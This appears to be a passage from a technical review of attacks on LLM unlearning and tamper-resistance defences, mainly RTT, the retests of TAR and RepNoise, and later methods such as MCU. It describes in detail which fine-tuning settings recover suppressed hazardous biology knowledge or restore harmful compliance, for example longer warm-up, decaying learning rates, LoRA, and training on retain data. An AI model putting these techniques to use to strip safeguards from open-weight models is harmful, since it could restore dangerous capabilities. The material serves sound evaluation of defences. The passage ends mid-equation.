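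$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

Recovery on multiple-choice questions may overstate how much a model could reveal in response to open questions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned WMDP-Bio. Accuracy returned to its original level when they scored the answer letter the model gave the highest probability, but not when they compared the probabilities of the written-out answers, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

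### What came back

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and a method they call random incorrect answer (RIA), which trains the model on a plain statement of each wrong option. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5% of its original value.

They tried six learning rates, doubling from $10^{-7}$ to $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Each run lasted six epochs, with a test after each one, and they kept the learning rate and epoch with the highest accuracy on V. They then repeated the procedure with a second choice of V. The optimizer was Lion, which usually needs lower learning rates than Adam, so the rates look smaller than those in other attacks. Their list of settings doesn't include the batch size, so the number of steps is unknown, but six epochs on 628 questions make 3,768 presentations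 per run.

On the three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method. Deeb and Roger tested whether this was because the need to protect the retain set had limited how strongly the methods could unlearn. They made RMU so strong on Years that retain accuracy dropped to 25%, and the attack still recovered the forgotten dates. The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released themselves.

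### Knowledge added by fine-tuning

Random Birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and RIA.

The low figure could mean either that the two methods removed the birthdays or that RTT was too weak to find them. A separate experiment, in which Deeb and Roger knew that the birthdays were still there, helps to decide between these. They froze the second half of a model's layers and fine-tuned the first half on birthdays until the model answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half and unlearned with gradient difference in the second. Because the weights that had learned the birthdays could not change, unlearning could only hide the birthdays. They used other random birthdays as the retain set, to push the model towards hiding particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general.

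Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. RTT quickly raised forget-set accuracy back to 83%, about the same as accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep. The unlearning required an extensive search and many failed runs, while the attack worked without repeated tries.

So RTT can recover birthdays that are still in the weights, at least when a model hides them in this way. That makes removal the better explanation for the low figures in the main experiment, but it isn't certain, because the two experiments used different retain sets and let unlearning change different layers.

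Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Gradient difference also comes close to running the original fine-tuning backwards, which it cannot do for a fact that appeared many times in pretraining, mixed in with everything else. But they used only one set of fine-tuned facts. An earlier version of that set contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and with that version RTT did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result for gradient difference and RIA reversed. It is unclear why a few duplicates mattered so much, since training on a name in T would, if anything, teach the model the wrong year for the same name in V.

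Later work on models that handle images as well as text supports the general point. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with invented ones, after the invented items were added by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster. This measures how quickly knowledge is lost before any attack, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the removal would withstand one.

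The distinction matters because many standard tests rely on inserted knowledge. *PULSE* (2025) points out that three common benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench, test only this kind. Sondej and colleagues excluded TOFU and MUSE from their RepSelect experiments for this reason, citing Deeb and Roger's result. A method that resists an attack on facts about TOFU's invented authors, as NPO did in the comparison of three models, may do much worse on biology that the model learned in pretraining.

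### Taking chance out of the recovery rate

The recovery rate has a floor well above zero, because a model that has lost everything can still guess. Deeb and Roger do not subtract chance, and the calculation that follows is not in their paper. Let $a_U$ and $a_O$ be the accuracies of the unlearned and original models after the attack, and let $c$ be the accuracy from guessing. A rate that runs from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for full recovery is

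$$R_c=\frac{a_U-c}{a_O-c}.$$

Suppose that the original model scores 72% after the attack. An unlearned model that only guesses scores 25%, and its recovery rate is already $25/72$, or 35%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% scores $0.88\times72=63.4\%$, and

$$R_c=\frac{63.4-25}{72-25}\approx 0.82.$$

The size of the correction depends on how well the original model does:

| Original model after the attack | Recovery rate from guessing alone | A rate of 88%, with chance removed |
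|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 72% | 35% | 82% |
| 98% | 26% | 84% |

The methods that scored above 88% still fail, since most of the knowledge came back with or without the correction. But the correction matters when comparing sets, because the same uncorrected rate means less recovery on a set where the original model scores lower. An uncorrected rate of 50% could mean that anywhere from none to a third of the knowledge was recovered.

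### The best of 36 scores

Six learning rates and six epochs give 36 scores for each choice of V, and the RTT score is the best of these. The estimate of how much picking the best score raises the result by chance is again not from Deeb and Roger.

Take a model that guesses on every question. Its score, averaged over two test groups of 157 questions, has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{314}}\approx 2.4\ \text{points}.$$

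The highest of 36 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. A model that knows nothing would therefore have a best score of around 30%, five points above chance. If the best epoch is chosen separately for each test group before averaging, the figure is a little over 31%. The real inflation should be smaller, because a model gives many of the same answers from one epoch to the next, so the 36 scores are far from independent. Deeb and Roger's published error margin, at most 5.5 points either way, covers the sampling error of a single averaged score but not the effect of choosing the best one.

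To confirm that T and V share no information, they applied RTT to a model that had never seen the birthdays. The highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%. Luck alone could produce about that accuracy as the best result of a sweep, although it would look suspicious as a single result because it is about two and a half standard deviations above chance. The check therefore supports their conclusion that the birthdays are independent.

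The same number also affects how to interpret the low recovery rates. If the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, as the one in the hidden-knowledge experiment did, a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, only three percentage points above that of a model with nothing to recover. Gradient difference and RIA may therefore have removed nearly all of the birthdays that the attack was meant to recover.

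Scores can also rise without luck or recovered facts because test questions often share patterns. An attacker can teach a pattern through T that also helps on V, as Feng and colleagues found with TOFU's invented authors. Something similar may happen in WMDP. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, a follow-up to the RTT design, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 computer-security questions on which the attack had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, but a rule like "pick the longest answer" would carry over from T to V.

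Both problems can be fixed by running the whole sweep on a control that never learned the facts and using its best score in place of 25%. The control has the same number of chances at a lucky score and benefits from the same shared patterns. If a control for the earlier example also reached 31.2%, the corrected recovery rate would be $(63.4-31.2)/(72-31.2)$, or about 79%. Deeb and Roger had no control for the pretrained facts, where one matters most, and relied on removing similar questions and separating subjects. For a set like Years, one could build a control from questions about events after the model's training data ends.

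### What the split can miss

Deeb and Roger say that passing their test does not guarantee removal. If each fact were hidden in a different part of a model's weights, training on T would uncover only the facts in T. Accuracy on V would stay at chance even if all of V were still in the weights. They tried to approximate this case in their experiment with hidden birthdays, but they are unsure how well it represents hiding that arises naturally.

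The design also works only for knowledge that comes in separate pieces. The paper gives the example of coding, which nobody can divide into two halves so that practising one doesn't help with the other. Any improvement on V might therefore be ordinary learning. The same is true of much laboratory skill. A smaller problem is the effort required, since each result needs a sweep and searching for attacks other than RTT would take even more work. The sweep is hard to skip, because a model protected by RepNoise returned to the original's level only after an especially wide one.

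Finally, safety may not require removal, since a fact left in the weights may not matter if it is hard enough to extract. Deeb and Roger accept this, but argue that removal is the safer target because people tend to overestimate how hard extraction is.

### Later experiments with the same split

Several later studies kept the split into T and V but changed the scoring. Sondej and Yang run the attack for 100 epochs, average the accuracy over blocks of ten epochs, and then take the peak. The averaging removes much of the random variation between epochs. They also score the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so a model that spreads its probability evenly gets a steady 25% instead of a score that varies with lucky guesses.

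Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for why so much knowledge came back in Deeb and Roger's study. In 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack, they recorded the accuracy when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. The attack usually restored accuracy to that level at most, so what the model had unlearned before any noticeable damage stayed unlearned, and the rest was reversible. On this account, Deeb and Roger found almost no robustness because they let unlearning do too much damage. The comparison is loose, though, because Sondej and Yang chose their 0.1% threshold by trial and error and describe Deeb and Roger's limit as a 5% change in retain loss, when it was a 5% drop in retain accuracy. The wording of the forget set may also have contributed. Sondej and Yang found that Deeb and Roger's statements padded each fact with harmless context, and that shorter sentences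 caused much less damage.

The most extensive comparison is from May 2026. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Years and smaller versions of the two WMDP sets, with 80% of the facts in T. After ordinary unlearning, they found, the attack often undid more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions that many texts share. Their method, minor component unlearning or MCU, resembles RepSelect in steering the changes towards the other, minor directions. It builds on two ideas from Sondej and Yang. MLP Breaking disrupts the outputs of the feed-forward layers, and CIR filters the dominant directions out of each update. These are their accuracies on V for Llama-3.1-8B:

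| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack | Years before attack | Years after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | not reported | 68.4% | not reported |
| Gradient ascent | 29.0% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

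The older methods fail here much as they did in 2024, while the methods in the last two rows end close to chance. After the attack, the gradient ascent model scores higher on WMDP-Bio than the original model did before any attack, so the attack must improve scores in some way besides undoing the unlearning. A recovery rate can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the original model's score after the same attack. They also lack a never-trained control.

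The test groups are also small. A fifth of the 144 biology questions is about 29, so ordinary accuracy near chance has a standard deviation of around eight points. Scoring by probability reduces this, but the difference between 29.7% and 26.4% is still weak evidence on its own. The consistency of the results is better evidence for MCU, since adding it reduced the gain from the attack on all three sets and in all three models that Xiao and colleagues tried. The advantage also held when they compared models that started from the same accuracy.

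Reporting the best score can make a defense, as well as an attack, look stronger than it is. Xiao and colleagues chose how many directions to avoid by looking for low accuracy after the attack, though on WMDP-Bio the choice made little difference as long as they avoided at least four. Sondej and colleagues, who also split their facts into T and V, acknowledge that averaging their ten best trials gives optimistic results for every method.

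RTT may no longer be the right attack for these newer methods. Xiao and colleagues argue that MCU is robust because the minor directions hold details specific to each text, which training on other texts cannot rebuild. This is very close to the case Deeb and Roger warned about, in which unlearning hides each fact separately and training on T does not recover V. A score near chance could therefore mean that MCU destroyed the facts or that it hid them one by one. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T, and accuracy on V stayed at 28% to 29%. But this attack also uses only T, so the same doubt applies.

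One way to settle it would be to train on the facts in V and see whether the unlearned model learns them faster than a model never trained on them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a test of this kind, using full fine-tuning on an even mixture of forget and retain text. A model unlearned with RMU returned to an ordinary model's loss within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of forget text. A model trained without the material took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. The test does not require independent facts, so it would also work for abilities such as coding, but it requires a model trained without the material.

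## Tampering Attack Resistance and RepNoise: two robustness claims retested

In 2024 two research teams reported that their defences, RepNoise and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), kept dangerous knowledge or behaviour out of a language model even when an attacker fine-tuned it. Both teams had tested this by attacking their own models. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran some of those attacks on the released models with small changes, such as a new random order for the training data, and recovered most of what the defences had suppressed.

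Both defences are for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot monitor or restrict what people do with downloaded copies, so any protection has to be in the weights themselves.

### How TAR trains against an attacker

TAR has two stages. The first, Random Mapping, resembles RMU but pushes each token's activations towards its own random vector. This stage alone reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 59.4% on average.

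The second stage rehearses those attacks, in rounds that go as follows:

1. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, the computer runs a fine-tuning attack for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the way, it works out which change to the weights would make the attacked model less sure of its predictions on held-out forget-set text.
3. It throws the attack away, returns to $\theta$ and applies those changes, along with more training on the retain set.

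TAR's developers ran 750 rounds. In symbols, they looked for weights that minimize

$$4\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[-H(a(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model after simulated attack $a$, and $H$ is the entropy of its predictions on the forget set, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so entropy can be at most $\ln 128{,}256\approx 11.76$. The developers also tried raising the attacker's ordinary loss, but that raised it only at the first step of the attack. With entropy, the loss stayed high for the whole rehearsal.

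Computing the exact gradient would require tracking the effect of a change in $\theta$ through all 64 steps. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed displacement $d$, so that $a(\theta)=\theta+d$, and applies the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to $\theta$.

Starting weights do well on the objective's first term if the simulated attack fails from them, whether because the knowledge has been erased or because the attack's own training goes wrong.

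The six attacks rehearsed for biology all used full fine-tuning with AdamW, a batch size of 64, and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ or $4\times10^{-5}$. None used warm-up or LoRA.

### What the average concealed

The developers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran 28 attacks to try to recover its biology knowledge. Most ran for 1,000 steps and two ran for 5,000, far longer than the rehearsals. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 70.5% for the original model, 24.0% after TAR, and 31.3% on average after the attacks. TAR also reduced accuracy on the MMLU subjects that the model should have kept, from 67.3% to 54.9%.

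A revised version of the paper reports up to 26 attacks, with 500 steps as the default. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio is 28.1% before the attacks and averages 35.2% after them. The current abstract claims resistance to hundreds of steps, a more modest claim than the one Qi and colleagues quote from the developers, which was resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

An average of 35.2% looks like a defence that mostly held. But suppose that six of the 26 attacks had reached 62% and the other 20 had averaged 27.2%:

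$$\frac{6\times62+20\times27.2}{26}\approx 35.2$$

These individual scores are invented, but they fit the published average. If they were real, an attacker who tried every attack on the list would have a model with 62% accuracy, so $R^*(B)$, the most that any attack within the budget can recover, would be at least 62%. The average instead measures the expected accuracy for an attacker who picks one attack from the list at random and tries no others.

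The average also depends on which attacks are included. Adding another 26 attacks that left accuracy at 28.1% would lower the average from 35.2% to 31.7% without any change in the model.

The original list of 28 attacks was uneven in this way. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different settings. Two of the 20 used Adadelta at learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$, and probably barely changed the weights, since the optimizer's usual learning rate is 1. Another two used LoRA, and both succeeded. The most effective attacks therefore made up a fourteenth of the average.

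The developers published the result of every attack and wrote that TAR was not robust to LoRA, but the main results table gave only the average.

### Five runs of the same attack

Qi and colleagues first reran three of the developers' attacks with the developers' code, changing only the seed. They ran each attack five times, with the training data in a different random order each time. They also repeated the LoRA attack and designed two attacks of their own. All six attacks ran for 1,000 steps with a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$.

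| Attack | Training data | Batch size | Learning-rate schedule | Developers' result | Result in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forget set | 32 | Constant | No recovery | Best of five above 60% |
| 2 | Forget set | 64 | Constant | About 45% | Best of five above 60% |
| 3 | Forget set | 64 | 30 steps of warm-up, then constant | No recovery | Best of five above 60% |
| 4 (LoRA) | Forget set | 64 | Constant | Most accuracy recovered | Same |
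| 5 (new) | Forget set | 64 | 100 steps of warm-up, then gradual decay | Not tested | Most accuracy recovered, consistently |
| 6 (new) | Retain set | 64 | 100 steps of warm-up, then gradual decay | Not tested | Most accuracy recovered |

For the first three attacks, the developers' results all fell within the range of the five new runs, so nobody had misreported anything. The results varied widely between runs, and the developers happened to get low ones. Their code was set to shuffle the training data, but a later step could restore a fixed order or overwrite the chosen seed. Anyone who reran the code to check might therefore have got the same result and thought it was stable.

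On the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, the best of five runs by a model that only guesses would average about 26.4%, so a score above 60% has to come from knowledge rather than luck.

The comparison with the developers' figures is less exact because the retests used a corrected model that the developers released in October 2024, while the figures in the original paper seem to describe the first release. The five new runs all attacked the same model, so this difference does not explain why their results ranged from about chance to above 60%.

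A little probability shows how much a single run can miss. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.3$, an evaluator who runs the attack once will report a failure 70% of the time, but an attacker who runs it five times will succeed at least once 83% of the time. Even five failures in a row are limited evidence of robustness, because an attack that works 45% of the time will fail five times running in about one case in 20. Ruling out a 10% success rate with the same confidence takes 29 failures in a row. Few evaluators can run that many repeats for every attack on a long list, which is a reason to look for attacks that work reliably and repeat those.

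The extra runs count towards the attack budget, which here becomes 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case for the defence over several seeds, because a defender cannot control which seed an attacker uses.

### RepNoise and the attacker's code

RepNoise has a different purpose from TAR. It is meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests after an attacker has fine-tuned it on examples of harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues reported that a protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 such examples. They acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence.

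Qi and colleagues kept to the learning rates Rosati and colleagues had tested ($3\times10^{-5}$, $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$). The original code used the attack examples in a fixed order and always took the model's most probable answer, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order, the published results again fell within the range of five runs. At the two higher learning rates, however, the most successful attack run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one after the same attack.

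They then replaced the attacker's training program with a standard one from Hugging Face, whose software most researchers in the field use. The attack succeeded more consistently, and the protected model was about as vulnerable as the unprotected one.

Part of the explanation may be an error in the original program. Software adds meaningless padding to the shorter texts in a batch so that all of them have the same length. The original attack computed its loss on the question and the padding as well as the answer, so part of each update trained the model to predict text that was irrelevant to the attack. The replacement computed the loss only on the answer. The two versions also differed in how the model generated its answers during the test, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the padding or of any other single change. It does show that a bug in the attacker's program can make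 a defence look stronger, and a defence's developers have little reason to look for one when the results are good.

Another problem was that 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data Rosati and colleagues had used to train and attack the model. It is hard to say whether this helped the defence or the attack, because both were trained on those questions. When Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate attack data and 699 new questions, they again found no significant difference between the protected and unprotected models.

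### A failed attack mistaken for missing knowledge

To understand why some runs against TAR failed and others succeeded, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the size of its gradients during training. In the two attacks that TAR's developers had reported as complete failures, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes in the weights, which broke the model before it could relearn anything.

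To test this idea, they made the early steps smaller. Attack 5 in the table is the same as attack 3, except that the learning rate climbs over 100 steps instead of 30 and then declines along a cosine curve instead of staying constant. The spike in the loss largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

The successful attack was also the gentler one overall. With a peak learning rate $\eta$, the summed learning rates, a rough limit on how far AdamW can move a weight, are

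$$\text{attack 3: } (15+970)\,\eta=985\,\eta,\qquad \text{attack 5: } (50+450)\,\eta=500\,\eta,$$

assuming that the decay runs all the way to zero. Attack 5 could push the weights only about half as far, yet it recovered more, and more reliably. Evaluators who assume that a higher learning rate or a longer run makes a stronger attack would have searched in the wrong direction.

The experiment shows that the learning-rate schedule matters, but the exact mechanism is still uncertain. AdamW rescales its updates, so a huge gradient does not by itself produce a huge step. The schedule probably matters because TAR's simulated attackers all started at the full learning rate. Training the model so that those attacks would end in confusion could easily have produced weights from which a full-sized first step, unlike a small one, leads to bad weights.

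The developers' own results contained a warning sign. They reported, with some surprise, that the loss in one attack stopped falling after 200 steps and never went below 7 in 1,000 steps, and they presented this as evidence of robustness. A loss of 7 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of $e^{-7}$, or about one in 1,100. An attack that leaves the loss this high has not taught the model even the biology text it is training on, let alone recovered other knowledge. The run is evidence that this particular attack fails, but the knowledge could still be in the weights. An evaluator can easily catch such cases by checking the attacker's training loss before interpreting the accuracy.

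A developer could fairly count a derailed attack as blocked if the attacker had no way around the obstacle. Here, a longer warm-up and a decaying learning rate were enough to get around it, and both are ordinary settings for stabilizing training.

### Recovery from text without the answers

The schedule explains why some attacks on TAR failed. The successful ones may have taught the model the knowledge again rather than recovered it, because attacks 1 to 5 trained on thousands of biology passages from the forget set. A typical run at batch size 64 presented 6,046 passages a total of 64,000 times, so it went through the data more than ten times.

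Attack 6 addresses this by training on the retain set, the text on which TAR was supposed to preserve the model's performance. It also recovered most of the accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model had really lost the knowledge, training on text that doesn't contain it could not bring it back. Che and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about other unlearning methods, using harmless biology passages.

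The retain set may have contained some relevant material. The developers report that many biology-related passages got into the retain set they used to train the first release, and attack 6 seems to have used an unfiltered collection. Even so, 42,426 general passages, seen about one and a half times each, are unlikely to have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. Comparison with a model never trained on that knowledge would have settled the question, but there was no such model.

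The developers had run a similar experiment with the opposite result. They fine-tuned the protected model on economics for 800 steps, which raised its accuracy on economics exams from 56.7% to 64.2% and left WMDP-Bio at 24.0%. They offered this as evidence that people could adapt the model for ordinary purposes without undoing the protection. But their learning rate was $2\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the peak in attack 6. Either the subject or the learning rate could account for the difference, and nobody has varied them separately.

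The evidence on RepNoise is clearer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers, using two different sets and five runs for each. The model still went back to answering many harmful requests, so it must have kept the ability to do so. This contradicts Rosati and colleagues' explanation that their method removes the information an attacker would need.

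### Recovery without any attack

A more basic problem was that the first release of TAR's biology model could still answer many WMDP-Bio questions before anyone had fine-tuned it. The standard test presents each question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Qi and colleagues tried two small changes to this format. One wraps the question in Llama 3's chat template, and the other adds a beginning-of-text marker.

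| Model | Plain question | Conversation layout | Start marker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| TAR, first release | 24.0% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| TAR, corrected release | 28.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% |

Adding the start marker alone raised the first release's accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%, or about 200 more correct answers. In the conversation layout, the model often wrote a sentence or two instead of starting with a letter. When people or GPT-4o read those replies and picked out the answer, accuracy was above 45%. The question format therefore caused part of the low starting score in the original paper.

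The developers traced a fault in the first release to the biology text in the retain set, which had trained the model to keep some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. They removed that text and released a corrected model, which scores close to chance in all four formats. Its 28.1% on plain questions matches the figure in the revised paper, which suggests that the revised results describe this model.

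The correction did not stop the fine-tuning attacks in the retest, which were run on the corrected release. That release was also worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and used GPT-2, a small language model, to measure the perplexity of the replies, or how improbable the text was. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first release and 16.4 for the corrected one, whose replies were often strings of unrelated words and symbols.

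Both releases had lost a good deal outside biology as well:

| Test | Original | First release | Corrected release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic exams) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

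The developers had measured usefulness with MMLU, which needs only a one-letter answer per question, and the loss of about ten points there looks tolerable. On GSM8K, which requires the model to write out several lines of working, the score fell almost to zero. The last row shows that the protected models also answered more harmful requests than the original did, which is the opposite of what a safety measure should achieve.

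The damage also makes attack results harder to interpret. If an attack only has to preserve the unlearned model's usefulness, that requirement is easy to meet when little usefulness is left, so an evaluator should also compare the attacked model with the original. The damage from TAR seems to vary with the implementation. The version Che and colleagues trained could barely hold a conversation, whereas the official releases kept most of their MT-Bench score.

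### Patches and bounded claims

TAR's developers regard weaknesses like its vulnerability to LoRA as gaps that further training can close, and one good example supports this view. An early version of TAR was vulnerable to attacks that mixed retain-set text with the forget set. One such attack reached 63.9% on WMDP-Bio, and the average over all 28 attacks was 50.2%. The developers added a 64-step version of that attack to those simulated during training. The same attack, run for 1,000 steps, then reached only 24.7%, and the overall average dropped to 31.3%. A single attack out of 28 cannot lower the average by 19 points, so the added training must have helped against other attacks too.

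Rehearsing LoRA attacks, or attacks with a long warm-up, might work equally well. But each patch protects only models released after it. The developers acknowledge that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so an attacker can keep trying new settings against a defence that no longer changes. Patching also weakens the test. Once the developers had trained against the mixed attack, including it among the 28 showed that the patch had worked but gave little evidence of how the model would fare against attacks they had not thought of.

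Qi and colleagues compare a good robustness claim to the rating on a safe, and do not ask for defences that withstand every attack. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools, and it is useful because the buyer knows both limits. An equivalent claim for an unlearned model would include the data and training methods the attacker may use, the range of settings the evaluators searched, the number of steps and runs they allowed, and the highest accuracy anyone reached within those limits.

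By that standard, changing the claim from thousands of steps to hundreds is an improvement, but it addresses only the time an attack takes and not the tools used, and LoRA is a very common tool. The retest doesn't directly refute the narrower claim, because all of its attacks ran for 1,000 steps. The much shorter attacks by Che and colleagues recovered little from their version of TAR, so the method may delay recovery.

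A safe that resists for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police in that time, but nobody interrupts an attacker who is working on a private copy of a model. The value of the delay then depends on how much computation it forces the attacker to do. Qi and colleagues estimate that a run of 1,000 steps against TAR takes about $9\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. At typical speeds, one of the H100 chips they used would finish that in less than an hour, so even a defence that reliably withstood several hundred steps would delay the attacker by less than an hour.

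## Changing one attacker setting at a time

In the retest of TAR, a longer warm-up and a decaying learning rate made an unreliable attack reliable. *Distance Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, tests such changes more systematically. It starts from a default attack on models that have unlearned 400 of TOFU's question-and-answer pairs, then varies the learning rate, the optimizer, the training data and the length of training one at a time. Of the 18 resulting attacks, ten were too weak, by the study's own standard, to show whether the unlearning had worked.

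### The measure and the default attack

The study scores each model by extraction strength, averaged over the forgotten answers. For one answer,

$$\mathrm{ES}=1-\frac{k}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the correct answer. The evaluator supplies the opening tokens and lets the model continue, always taking its most probable next token, and $k$ is the smallest number of tokens after which the model completes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, its score is 0.25. Recovery is the rise in the average score, $\Delta\mathrm{ES}=\mathrm{ES}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{ES}_{\text{before}}$.

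The unlearned models are versions of Llama-3.2-1B treated with RMU, NPO or the study's own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP). FRP sets 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero, choosing those that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

The default attack trains for one epoch with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ on the forget and retain sets together, about 4,000 examples. These include the 400 pairs that the test covers, so some of the rise in scores may be ordinary learning. The never-trained reference's scores give an idea of how much.

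### Learning rate

| Learning rate | Never-trained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

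At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, RMU looks like the most robust of the three methods, with the lowest score after the attack and the smallest gain. Doubling the rate makes RMU by far the least robust. At $10^{-4}$, the three methods are practically tied.

Part of the jump between the first two rates may come from the measure, because extraction strength counts a token only when it becomes the model's most probable choice. A score based on probabilities might have shown some recovery at $5\times10^{-6}$.

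The attack fails at $10^{-4}$ for a different reason. A gradient describes how the loss changes close to the current weights, and a large enough step moves the weights too far for that description to hold. The RMU and NPO models lost more than a fifth of their utility score, which combines nine measures of performance on material they should keep, and the FRP model lost about a sixth. If an attack may reduce utility by at most 10%, this one doesn't count for any of the three models.

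The best learning rate also depends on the unlearning method. Scores peak at $2\times10^{-5}$ for RMU and at $5\times10^{-5}$ for NPO and FRP. The gain for NPO and FRP at the higher rate may come from new learning rather than recovered knowledge, since the reference improves by about as much between the two rates. But an evaluator who tuned the attack on NPO and then applied it to RMU would have recovered little more than half of what $2\times10^{-5}$ recovers.

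### Optimizer

The study ran five optimizer settings, all at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from RMU, with or without momentum (which carries part of each step into the next). Adafactor, a memory-saving variant of Adam, ruined every model. Adagrad worked well, raising RMU to 0.597 and NPO to 0.208 with no loss of utility. The last row of the table gives the results for AdamW, the fifth setting.

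*Distance Is Not Enough* concludes that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate, but its experiment can't separate the two, because the same nominal rate produces different step sizes under different optimizers. If the gradient over all 1.2 billion weights has length 1, a typical weight's component is $1/\sqrt{1.2\times10^{9}}\approx3\times10^{-5}$. At a rate of $10^{-4}$, plain gradient descent would move that weight by about $3\times10^{-9}$ per step, while AdamW would move it by about $10^{-4}$, more than 30,000 times as far. Momentum at the study's setting of 0.9 can enlarge the gradient descent steps at most tenfold.

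Adagrad divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients, so its steps shrink as training goes on. If the gradients stay about the same size, step $t$ has size $\eta/\sqrt{t}$, where $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate. Over a run of 125 to 500 steps, the average step size is between 9% and 17% of $\eta$, or $0.9$ to $1.7\times10^{-5}$. This is close to the range in which AdamW did best against RMU, and the two optimizers gave similar results (0.597 for Adagrad, 0.611 for AdamW at $2\times10^{-5}$). Adagrad may have worked mainly because its steps were a suitable size. Plain gradient descent at a much higher rate, or Adafactor at a lower one, might have worked as well.

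### Training data and length

With the default settings, training on the retain set alone left RMU at 0.039, while training on the retain and forget sets together raised it to 0.461. The two attacks differ by only 400 of about 4,000 examples, so access to the forgotten examples clearly mattered. An attacker who had only paraphrases of them made no progress, leaving RMU at 0.037.

The gradient suggests why retain data is a weak substitute. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer,

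$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i\,x_j,$$

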